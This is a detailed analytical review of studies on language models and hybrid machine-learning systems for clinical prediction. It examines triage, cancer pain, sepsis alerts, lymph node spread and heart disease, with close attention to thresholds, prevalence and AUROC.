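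### How much of the triage result was diagnostic skill

All the models Yamin and colleagues tested ranked the 576 cases well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99. One of them was GPT-5-mini, the model reported to be behind ChatGPT Health, so the researchers attribute much of that tool's failure to its threshold rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

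That last result is too good to come from a change of threshold alone, which would usually add some false alarms. Yamin and colleagues also note that, at the same rate of false alarms, the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow. So the tool used the information less well than the model could, and no single threshold explains its answers. The researchers could not investigate further, because the version of ChatGPT Health from the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

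According to the supplement, the 64 emergencies are versions of just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool missed 28 of the 32 asthma cases and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. It missed none of 128 further cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The 48% therefore mostly reflects how the tool handled one patient with asthma. In its explanations, the tool often pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. But the versions with test results also included reduced peak flow and raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which point to approaching respiratory failure, so the misses look at least partly like an error of medical judgment.

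An AUROC of 0.99 on two emergency scenarios is similarly limited evidence of skill. When Yamin and colleagues added the borderline cases and the textbook emergencies, giving 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases, the models with high reasoning had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94. These are still good, but the cases are tidy written summaries, and real patients may leave out or misdescribe important symptoms.

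The answer format may also have caused some of the misses. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave five models an asthma case 25 times requiring them to choose a lettered answer and 25 times letting them answer in free text.

| Emergency care recommended, of 25 | Forced choice of A to D | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
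| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

The same model could miss nearly every emergency or none, depending on the reply format. But the effect was not stable. With the original study's exact prompts, which also required models to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 7. Across 17 scenarios, natural messages raised the share of correct answers only from 63.6% to 70.1%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the five models tested, judged the free-text replies, including their own, and may have made errors.

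Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models while the models processed 60 case descriptions. The classifiers distinguished emergencies from other cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the prompt called for a letter or free text. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the models had the information but lost some of it in turning it into an answer.

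One weakness of this evidence is that the classifier may have been trained on another version of the scenario it was tested on, which would make the task easier. The 60 descriptions appear to be 30 scenarios in two versions each, and the researchers tested each description with a classifier trained on the other 59. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model but lowered it by 7 and 10 points in the other two.

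### Changing the last model in a chain

Replacing one model in a system of several language models can also make the system say yes more readily. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that estimates from hospital records whether a patient will die during the next hospital visit, or will return within 15 days of discharge. Two copies of a language model act as analysts. One compares the patient with a similar past patient who had the outcome, and the other with a similar past patient who did not. Neither analyst receives the outcomes. A third model, the integrator, reads both comparisons and gives a probability, and the system predicts the outcome if the probability is above 0.5.

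Hou and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120B, for the analysts, and either the same model or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for the integrator. The table shows the results on four test sets from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Their text gives a death rate of 19.2% for MIMIC-III and 5.4% for MIMIC-IV, but their results table has the two rates the other way round. Their results table is probably correct, because they separately count 190 deaths among 987 MIMIC-IV patients, or 19.3%.

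| | Death, MIMIC-IV | Death, MIMIC-III | Return, MIMIC-IV | Return, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 19.2% | 5.4% | 46.5% | 54.8% |
| Always-negative rule, accuracy | 80.8% | 94.6% | 53.5% | 45.2% |
| Large integrator, accuracy | 78.7% | 74.4% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Small integrator, accuracy | 66.4% | 36.4% | 46.1% | 53.4% |
| Large integrator, sensitivity | 14.7% | 22.2% | 43.5% | 42.1% |
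| Small integrator, sensitivity | 61.1% | 59.3% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| Large integrator, AUROC | 0.730 | 0.533 | 0.454 | 0.485 |
| Small integrator, AUROC | 0.706 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.487 |

The always-negative rule is more accurate than both versions on the first three test sets. On the fourth, where most patients returned, it is the least accurate, but predicting a return for every patient would be 54.8% accurate, which is also better than both versions.

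On MIMIC-IV deaths, the small integrator found 116 of the 190 patients who died and the large one found 28. The small integrator also raised 258 false alarms, compared with 48 for the large one, or about 2.4 more false alarms for each additional death it found. The small integrator's AUROC was slightly lower, so it did not rank patients better. The large model working alone, with no analysts or added material, had the highest AUROC, at 0.763. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of their design is a different threshold. They could have lowered the large integrator's cut-off from 0.5 until it also found 61% of the deaths and then compared the false alarms, but they report sensitivity and specificity only at 0.5.

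The prompt changed along with the integrator model. The large integrator was instructed to search for medical evidence before answering, while the small one had no search tool. The difference in models is still the likelier cause, because sensitivity was almost the same, at 60.0%, with Qwen in all three roles and the search tool available.

Hou and colleagues chose the mixed design after a trial on 100 patients, 54 of whom had died. The small integrator was more accurate in the trial, at 58% compared with 44% for the large one, but the large one was more accurate on the full test set, at 78.7% compared with 66.4%. The two would be equally accurate at a prevalence of about 37% given their sensitivity and specificity in the trial, or 36% given those on the full set. Prevalence was above this level in the trial and below it in the full set. The trial patients were also harder to classify, but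 the change in prevalence is enough to reverse the ranking.

The paper also compares its design with Claude 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. In predicting deaths on MIMIC-IV, the two had similar average F1 scores, and Claude's sensitivity was only 15.8%. This shows little about current commercial models, which are several generations newer. Claude's figures are also inconsistent. If 19.2% of patients died and Claude identified 15.8% of them, its accuracy could be at most 83.8%, even with no false alarms (80.8% from survivors plus 3.0% from deaths). The paper gives 84.5%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or comes from a different group of patients.

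Hou and colleagues counted the conditions in each patient's record to explain why the integrators differed. Both integrators gave higher risks of death to patients with more conditions, but Qwen's estimates passed 0.5 at a lower count. This produced a usable trade-off for deaths because the number of conditions is related to the risk of dying. Qwen also gave patients with more conditions a higher risk of returning to hospital, and it flagged nearly everyone, with a specificity of about 4% on MIMIC-IV.

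A different threshold would not have made the predictions of return much better than chance. The AUROCs in the table are all close to 0.5, so patients who returned scored no higher than those who did not. A simple classifier trained on the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in the same records reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on MIMIC-IV and 0.48 on MIMIC-III. The records seem to hold little information about who will return, perhaps because that depends on what happens after discharge, such as whether patients take their medicine and have help at home.

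## Hybrid systems that combine a trained model with a language model

Researchers who build a hybrid system usually report that it beats the trained model alone. The gain can come from ranking patients better or from flagging more of them, which the trained model could do alone with a lower threshold.

### Routing, revising and voting

A routing system uses two cut-offs instead of one. The trained model scores every patient, and predicts negative below the lower cut-off and positive above the upper one. Only the patients in between go to the language model. This saves computing time and limits the number of errors that a poor language model can introduce. It also limits the benefit, because a positive patient with a very low score from the trained model is never sent to the language model.

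In a revising system, the language model receives a prompt for every patient containing the patient's record and the trained model's probability, and replies with a new probability. In a voting system, each model makes its own prediction and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or a weighted average, combines them.

In some hybrid systems, the language model does not make or change the prediction. In ClaMPAPP, Bateni and Abdolali's appendicitis system, it only extracts features from notes for a trained classifier. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* by Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), it explains a trained model's risk score for patients with heart failure, so the system's sensitivity and specificity are those of the trained model.

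The rule for combining two models can by itself change the operating point. In an invented example, a trained model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a language model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. The two models' errors are independent, so a mistake by one on a patient does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at prevalence 10% | Accuracy at prevalence 50% |
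|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 80% | 90% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Language model | 80% | 70% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Flag if either model says yes | 96% | 63% | 66.3% | 79.5% |
| Flag only if both say yes | 64% | 97% | 93.7% | 80.5% |

Both combinations have lower balanced accuracy than the trained model alone, but researchers could still report that the "either" rule raised sensitivity by 16 points, or that the "both" rule raised accuracy by almost 5 points in a group where 10% are positive. Real models use the same records and tend to make some of the same mistakes, so these changes would be smaller.

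### Predicting pain in patients with lung cancer

The cancer-pain system from Zhuang and colleagues is a routing system. They used the records of 266 people with lung cancer at a hospital in Kunming, China, to predict pain episodes at 48 and 72 hours after admission. They tried ten kinds of trained model and kept the best for each time. The two they kept, Extra Trees and CatBoost, combine many decision trees. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested a model on each group after training it on the other four.

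The language model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It received laboratory results, medication records, the patient's main complaint and clinical notes. In one variant, the researchers also gave it the five most relevant passages from the World Health Organization's cancer-pain guidelines, a set of American guidelines and the hospital's own dosing rules.

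The published rates are consistent with 47 positive patients at 48 hours and 28 at 72 hours. For example, the hybrid's 48-hour sensitivity of 0.936 corresponds to detecting 44 of the 47 positive patients. The numbers of missed cases and false alarms in the table follow from these counts.

| | Missed at 48 h, of 47 | False alarms, of 219 | Accuracy | Missed at 72 h, of 28 | False alarms, of 238 | Accuracy |
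|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-negative rule | 47 | 0 | 82.3% | 28 | 0 | 89.5% |
| Trained model | 8 | 27 | 86.8% | 8 | 16 | 90.9% |
| Language model | 13 | 80 | 65.0% | 10 | 80 | 66.2% |
| Language model with guidelines | 7 | 61 | 74.4% | 6 | 54 | 77.4% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 30 | 87.6% | 5 | 17 | 91.7% |

The guidelines improved the language model on both measures. At 48 hours, it missed 6 fewer patients and raised 19 fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both. With the guidelines, the language model was slightly more sensitive than the trained model, detecting one more patient at 48 hours and two more at 72. But it raised more than twice as many false alarms as the trained model and was much less accurate than the always-negative rule. At 72 hours, it would be more accurate than the trained model only if more than about 69% of patients had pain.

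At 72 hours, so few patients were in pain that accuracy barely distinguishes the trained model and the hybrid from a rule that predicts no pain for every patient. The trained model classified 4 more patients correctly than this rule, and the hybrid 6 more, although the hybrid detected 23 of the 28 pain episodes and the rule detected none.

At 48 hours, the hybrid missed 3 patients, compared with 8 for the trained model, and raised three more false alarms. At 72 hours, it missed 5 patients instead of 8 and raised one more false alarm. Zhuang and colleagues write that the hybrid reduced missed pain alerts by 10.6% and 10.7%, but these figures are increases in sensitivity in percentage points. They also write that the design reduces false positives, which is true only in comparison with the language model alone.

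The largest gain in ranking came from detailed medication data, not from the language model. Zhuang and colleagues first trained their models without these data, and the best AUROC at 48 hours was 0.886. They then sorted the drugs in each patient's medication records into three strengths and added the recent doses as features. This raised the AUROC to 0.958 before the language model made any predictions. At 72 hours, the AUROC with the same features was 0.901.

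### How the hybrid turns a no into a yes

The hybrid averages the two models' probabilities only when the trained model's probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. In one published example, a patient with lung nodules and poorly controlled pain was receiving morphine through a pump. The trained model gave a probability of 0.24, so the system also used the language model, which gave 0.95. The average was 0.595, and the system predicted pain. Another patient had abdominal cramps and was taking a low dose of slow-release morphine. The trained model gave 0.37 and the language model 0.70, for an average of 0.535, and the system again predicted pain. Both predictions were correct.

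In a third case, the average was 0.49 and the system predicted no pain. The threshold for the final probability must therefore be between 0.49 and 0.535, and is probably 0.5. If so, the system flags a patient in the band whenever the two probabilities add to at least 1. A patient with 0.25 from the trained model needs at least 0.75 from the language model, and a patient with 0.45 needs at least 0.55.

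This rule can change a prediction in either direction, but it mostly changes negatives to positives. The part of the band where the trained model predicts no pain, from 0.2 to 0.5, is three times as wide as the part where it predicts pain, from 0.5 to 0.6. Few patients had pain, so low scores were probably more common than high ones. The language model also tended to overestimate the risk, with 80 false positives at 48 hours on its own. The hybrid flagged 74 patients at 48 hours and 40 at 72 hours, while the trained model flagged 66 and 36.

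Suppose the language model gave every patient a probability of 0.7. The average of the two models' probabilities would reach 0.5 whenever the trained model's probability was at least 0.3, so the hybrid would make the same predictions as the trained model with a threshold of 0.3. It would catch more patients than the trained model with a threshold of 0.5, even though the language model had added no information to distinguish one patient from another.

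The study therefore also needed to test the trained model alone at a lower threshold, but Zhuang and colleagues report it at only one threshold. If that model could catch 44 of the 47 patients while raising 30 or fewer false alarms, the notes and guidelines added nothing at 48 hours. If it raised 50 false alarms to catch that many, the hybrid was better.

The hybrid's reported AUROCs, 0.958 and 0.901, are identical to the trained model's. Averaging in a second probability for many patients would normally change at least the third decimal, so the hybrid's figures may actually be the trained model's. If they are correct, the hybrid ranked patients no better overall than the trained model.

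The AUROC also gives a rough idea of what a lower threshold would achieve. An AUROC of 0.958 leaves an area of 0.042 above the ROC curve. At thresholds stricter than the one used, the trained model's sensitivity was at most 83%, which accounts for at least 0.123 × 0.17 = 0.021 of that area. At most 0.021 remains for the looser thresholds, so the average sensitivity there must be about 97% or higher. This calculation is approximate because the AUROC is an average over the five groups. It shows that a lower threshold would have caught most of the 8 missed patients, but not how many false alarms it would have caused.

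Another estimate uses the hybrid's 8 additional flags at 48 hours, 5 of which were correct. If the trained model's scores were accurate probabilities, slightly under half of the patients scored just below 0.5 would have pain, so flagging the 8 patients with the next-highest scores would correctly identify nearly 4. The language model could then have added as few as one or two correct flags. This estimate is rough because the scores were not perfectly calibrated.

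In one example, the researchers write that the hybrid corrected a false positive by the trained model, which gave the patient a 0.43 probability of pain, while the language model gave 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained model had already correctly predicted no pain, and the language model's estimate moved the score toward the wrong answer. The description makes sense only if the trained model used a threshold below 0.43, which the researchers do not mention.

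The hybrid averaged 0.41 seconds per patient, which was faster than the language model with guidelines (0.92 seconds) but slower than the trained model (0.05 seconds). These times imply that about 39% of patients, or roughly 100, went to the language model. The main effect of sending them there was to add 8 flagged patients at 48 hours and 4 at 72 hours.

### The same system on later patients

Zhuang and colleagues then tested the hybrid on 130 patients enrolled between August 2025 and February 2026. The published rates correspond to 40 patients with pain at 48 hours and 27 at 72 hours, so pain was much more common than in the first group.

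| | 48 h, first 266 | 48 h, later 130 | 72 h, first 266 | 72 h, later 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 17.7% | 30.8% | 10.5% | 20.8% |
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 70.0% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 84.4% | 92.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy | 87.6% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| Always-negative rule, accuracy | 82.3% | 69.2% | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| AUROC | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.901 | 0.880 |

At 48 hours, the hybrid missed 12 of 40 patients with pain, compared with 3 of 47 in the earlier group. The higher prevalence in the later group does not explain the drop in accuracy, because the system would have been 88.6% accurate there if its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. It also underestimated risk for patients in the 0.2 to 0.4 range, where underestimates lead to missed cases of pain.

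Performance fell less for the 72-hour predictions. Sensitivity was slightly higher than in the first group, but specificity was about 9 points lower, with 17 false alarms among 103 patients without pain compared with 17 among 238 in the first group. Zhuang and colleagues emphasize that the system missed only 4 patients with pain.

The researchers describe the performance as consistent with the earlier results, which is true of the 72-hour AUROC but not the 48-hour one. Some of the drop is probably due to choices they made using the first 266 patients, including picking the best of ten models and setting the limits of the band. They tested only the hybrid on the later patients, so the results do not show whether it still had an advantage over the trained model.

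### Sepsis alerts in two emergency departments

A routing system can also use a language model to remove alarms. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Their hospital group in San Diego already used COMPOSER, a trained model that calculates sepsis risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other data.

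The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, sends an alert when the score is above 0.75 and none when it is below 0.5. For scores in between, a language model called Mixtral 8x7B searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a positive blood culture. A separate calculator uses Bayes' rule to estimate from these signs the probability of each of 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

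The researchers tested it on live data from May 1 to June 15, 2024, without showing the alerts to staff. The test included 754 emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

| | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6 | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Hybrid that estimates only the likelihood of sepsis | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
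| Hybrid that ranks 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

At these rates, COMPOSER alone and the full hybrid would each have detected about 98 of the 139 sepsis cases, but COMPOSER alone would have raised about 290 false alarms and the hybrid about 70. This is a much better comparison than the one in the pain study because both systems have the same sensitivity. Raising COMPOSER's threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but doing so usually means missing more sepsis cases. If the counts are right, the notes helped the system distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

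However, the counting method favored the full hybrid. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions. For a patient without sepsis, they counted a false alarm only if severe sepsis was first on the list. If it ranked third for a patient without sepsis, it could therefore cause an alert in practice without counting as a false alarm. The simpler hybrid did not rank conditions, so this rule should not have affected it. Its positive predictive value rose less, from 25.1% to 36.3%, but that rise is better evidence that the notes helped.

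The reported sensitivity is also higher than it would be among emergency patients in general. Shashikumar and colleagues included only patients with at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5, so patients with sepsis whose scores never exceeded 0.5 do not count as missed. This does not affect the positive predictive value, since neither system would have flagged those patients.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the language model. In an earlier test on past patients, they instructed Mixtral to decide directly from the notes whether a patient with a score between 0.5 and 0.75 had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 34.4% and its positive predictive value 35.1%. On the same patients, both hybrids had a sensitivity of 72.1%, with a positive predictive value of 52.9% for the full hybrid and 31.9% for the simpler one. At least in this system, Mixtral was more useful for finding signs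 in the notes than for making the diagnosis. It is an older open model, and a current one might do better at both.

Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of the full hybrid's false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. An alert might have helped these patients even though they did not develop sepsis. The doctors knew they were reviewing false alarms from their own system, which may have influenced their judgment.

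The hybrid COMPOSER-LLM later replaced COMPOSER in daily use. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* had evaluated COMPOSER's introduction without a language model, and Shashikumar and colleagues report that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 17% in relative terms. The evidence on the hybrid concerns how doctors responded to its alerts. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares 2,539 alerts from COMPOSER with 1,978 from the hybrid. Doctors answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of COMPOSER's alerts and 18–22% of the hybrid's. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

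The first period lasted 20 months and the second 8, so alerts rose from about 127 to about 247 a month. Although a smaller share was dismissed, the number dismissed would have risen from roughly 35 to roughly 50 a month. The abstract gives no reason for the increase in alerts, which could reflect more patients, the lower cut-off of 0.5 or a change in how the hospitals counted alerts. It also does not report sensitivity, so it does not show whether the hybrid missed more or fewer cases of sepsis in use.

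### Revising a trained model's probability

Lung cancer can spread to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, which affects whether patients should have other treatment before surgery. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, predicted this spread for 767 patients who had surgery at a Beijing hospital between 2010 and 2018. The removed tissue showed that the cancer had spread to these nodes in 104 patients (13.6%), so predicting no spread for every patient would have been 86.4% accurate.

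The researchers trained four models and gave each model's predicted probability to a language model, together with the patient's history, blood tests and scan report. They prompted the language model to estimate the risk from the patient's data first, then revise the estimate using the trained model's probability. They ran each prompt five times and combined the five answers by taking their mean, median, maximum or minimum.

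The article compares the systems by AUROC and average precision, and reports sensitivity and specificity only in an appendix. Average precision is the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the model identifies more cases. It depends on prevalence, and a random ranking of these patients would score about 0.136.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.752 | 0.402 |
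| Logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.387 |
| Four trained models combined | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.4 alone, mean of five answers | 0.756 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone, mean of five answers | 0.749 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.4 nano revising the random forest | 0.781 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 nano revising logistic regression | 0.772 | 0.420 |

The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.781 and an average precision of 0.420 for the new method, but the two figures come from different systems.

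A lower threshold could explain the pain study's results but not these gains, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The gains are small, at most about 0.03. The hybrid had a higher AUROC than the trained model in 47 of the 48 combinations of language model, trained model and pooling method, but all the combinations used the same 104 positive patients, so the 47 results are not independent.

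Average precision improved less reliably than AUROC. When the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 revised the random forest's probabilities, the AUROC rose to 0.763 but the average precision fell from 0.402 to 0.368. Average precision gives more weight to patients with the highest scores, so the revision may have made those scores less reliable while improving the order of the other patients.

*The Power of Combining Data and Knowledge* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested whether it mattered to tell the language model to estimate the risk first. It used the same 767 patients and an older model, GPT-4o. Without the instruction, the revised probabilities were no better than the originals. For the random forest, the AUROC was 0.752 before revision and 0.749 after. GPT-4o's explanations suggested that it mostly adopted the trained model's number. With the instruction,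 and with three answers averaged, the AUROC was 0.778.

The test without the instruction seems to have used one answer per patient, so pooling may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 did not improve on the trained models even with the instruction.

GPT-4o alone had an AUROC of 0.714, and GPT-5.4 alone reached 0.756, about as good as the trained models. With the newer model, the best hybrid's AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.781. The records may not contain enough information about the lymph nodes for a better language model to add much, although a study of one hospital's patients cannot establish that.

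Yu and colleagues combined the four trained models with one another, but they do not report a simple average of the trained model's probability and the language model's own estimate, which would have been a useful control. Averaging two models with similar AUROCs and partly different errors often ranks patients better than either does alone. If the average did as well as the revision, there would be no need to give the language model the trained model's probability.

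A hospital would also have to choose a threshold for the revised probabilities. Yu and colleagues trained three of their models with weights that make the two classes count equally, which raises the predicted probabilities when only 13.6% of patients are positive. The language model starts from those inflated probabilities and may correct them only partly, so a threshold of 0.5 would have no particular meaning.

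### Voting on heart disease

Amin, Ahmmod and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction*, combined votes from trained models and language models. They merged five public collections into 1,190 patient records with 11 features each, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and set aside a fifth of the records for testing. Accuracy was 92.4% for the best single trained model, 95.78% for five trained models voting together, and 96.62% for the hybrid.

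On a test set of 238 patients, these last two accuracies correspond to 228 and 230 correct predictions. The paper's text describes heart disease as the rare class but gives no prevalence, and the four counts appear only in its figures. From the text alone, a reader cannot work out how the always-negative rule would score or whether the two-patient difference came from missed cases or false alarms.

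The paper is also unclear about how the votes were combined. In one part, Amin and colleagues weight each group's vote by its accuracy. For one patient, both trained models voted for heart disease, with weights of 0.95 and 0.93, and all four language model votes were against, with weights of 0.776, 0.776, 0.726 and 0.726. The weighted share of votes for heart disease is 1.88 / 4.88 = 0.385, which gives a prediction of no heart disease, but the paper reports a risk of 0.77. In another part, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combines the trained models' probabilities with GPT-4.1's predictions.

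Weighting votes by accuracy is a poor choice when one class is rare. In a group where 10% have the disease, a rule that always predicts no disease would get a larger vote than a model with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

The reported accuracies may also describe different sets of patients. The individual language models' accuracies match counts out of all 1,190 records. For example, one model's 81.34% is 968 out of 1,190, and no whole number out of 238 gives that percentage. The trained models' 93.78% accuracy under a simple majority vote also matches a count out of 1,190 and none out of 238. If Amin and colleagues calculated it on all the records, it includes patients whose records were used to train the models, which would make the ensemble look more accurate than it is on new patients.

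## Larger comparisons of trained models and language models

Most of the studies so far tested a few systems on one or two outcomes, but several groups have run broader comparisons, with many models, several outcomes or hundreds of thousands of records. Most of these comparisons rank the systems by AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, so their rankings should also hold where the outcome is rarer or more common, provided the patients are similar.

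### Trained models ahead on tables of data

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, the family of models that includes XGBoost. One task was to predict from a patient's first measurements in an emergency department whether they would go to intensive care within 24 hours, using 393,576 records from MIMIC-IV. The other was to predict whether a patient would leave the hospital within 24 hours, using 28,880 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The language models made predictions for 1,500 randomly chosen cases from each dataset.

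Besides AUROC, the researchers report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A lower score is better.

| | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.042 | 0.847 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.219 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
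| GPT-4 with similar patients as examples | 0.610 | 0.152 | 0.638 | 0.246 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.060 | 0.537 | 0.384 |

The trees lead on both measures in both tasks, so they would still rank first if the measure or prevalence changed, but the order of the two GPT models would change. In the intensive-care task, GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance but has a much better Brier score than GPT-4. A rule that gives every patient a risk of zero has a Brier score equal to the prevalence, so it would match GPT-3.5's 0.060 if 6% of patients went to intensive care. In the discharge task, GPT-4 had a slightly worse Brier score than a rule that gives everyone a risk of 50%, which always scores 0.25.

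Some of the setup favored the trees. For the discharge task, Brown and colleagues used 15 features from audit logs, which record what staff do in the hospital's computer system, chosen for their importance to a gradient-boosted model. Medical knowledge helps little in reading such logs. Brown and colleagues also replaced missing numbers with −1, which a tree can learn to treat as missing. But the intensive-care task used ordinary information such as vital signs and age, and the trees' lead there was even larger.

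Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tested 15 language models and six trained models on seven outcomes in intensive-care patients. They trained the six models with default settings on 6,600 patients and tested on 600. The table compares XGBoost with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language model that best ranked patients by risk of death, on MIMIC-III patients. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the prevalence of the outcome.

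| Outcome | Prevalence | XGBoost, AUROC | Claude, AUROC | XGBoost, average precision | Claude, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.815 | 0.737 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 29.1% | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.488 |
| Acute kidney injury | 55.0% | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.759 |
| Sepsis | 46.9% | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.796 | 0.610 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 69.5% | 0.731 | 0.587 | 0.832 | 0.754 |
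| More than one intensive-care stay | 17.7% | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.374 | 0.200 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.686 | 0.467 | 0.247 | 0.115 |

XGBoost scores highest in every row on both measures. It ranked patients much worse for early intensive care than for death, but its average precision is higher for early intensive care because more than two thirds of patients had that outcome. Average precision therefore cannot show which of two outcomes a model predicts better unless their prevalences are similar.

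Wang and colleagues found one case, across all models and outcomes on MIMIC-III, in which a language model beat every trained model. A Gemini Flash model had an average precision of 0.854 for early intensive care, compared with 0.847 for a random forest. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.646 compared with 0.726, so its small advantage depends on the choice of measure.

For return to hospital, 13 of the 15 language models had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to give higher risks to patients who did not return. One likely reason is that 27% of the patients in the sample died in hospital and could not return, and the researchers do not list them among the exclusions. A language model that gives the sickest patients the highest risk would rank many of those who died first. A trained model could learn from the labels that the sickest patients rarely return. The best trained model, logistic regression,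 had an AUROC of 0.733.

Language models do not seem to process tables like a weaker version of a trained model. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) searched for the standard model whose predictions were closest to a language model's on a collection of real datasets. The best match agreed with the language model on only 64.8% of predictions, and the next 29 models were almost as close. A hospital therefore cannot easily infer from a trained model's errors which patients a language model will get wrong.

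### Language models ahead on clinical notes

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, compared 15 GPT-type language models with 11 trained models for structured records and five older language models. The older language models turn text into numbers, and researchers then train them on labelled notes. The strongest of these, GatorTron, had already been trained on medical text, including notes from MIMIC-III. Each test set had 200 patients. The table gives AUROCs. The GatorTron figures for discharge summaries come from an earlier version of *ClinicRealm* (2024).

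| Outcome and data | Positive, of 200 | Trained on labelled patients | Language model without such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, notes from the first 24 hours | 20 | 0.880 (GatorTron) | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Death, discharge summary | 17 | 0.915 (GatorTron) | 0.979 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Return within 30 days, discharge summary | 53 | 0.760 (GatorTron) | 0.876 (o3-mini) |
| Death, structured records | 17 | 0.943 (AdaCare) | 0.860 (GPT-4o with examples) |
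| Return within 30 days, structured records | 53 | 0.825 (LSTM) | 0.657 (GPT-5) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models now "decisively outperform" the older models on notes, while trained models with enough data still do better on structured records. The AUROC results favor the same models in both cases, but the result for notes is weaker than "decisively" suggests.

Only the notes from the first 24 hours test a real prediction of death, because doctors write discharge summaries after the stay has ended. The researchers removed words such as "deceased", but a summary of a patient's last days would still usually reveal the outcome. They acknowledge this and describe the task as document classification. On the 24-hour notes, DeepSeek-R1 led by 2.8 percentage points, but only 20 patients died. Moving one of those patients from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower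 its AUROC by about 5 points.

Zhu and colleagues also limited the older models to 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 380 English words, while the newer models could use up to 8,192 tokens. GatorTron may therefore have missed important information in the later parts of long notes. The comparison does not separate the effect of how well a model interprets text from the effect of how much text it received.

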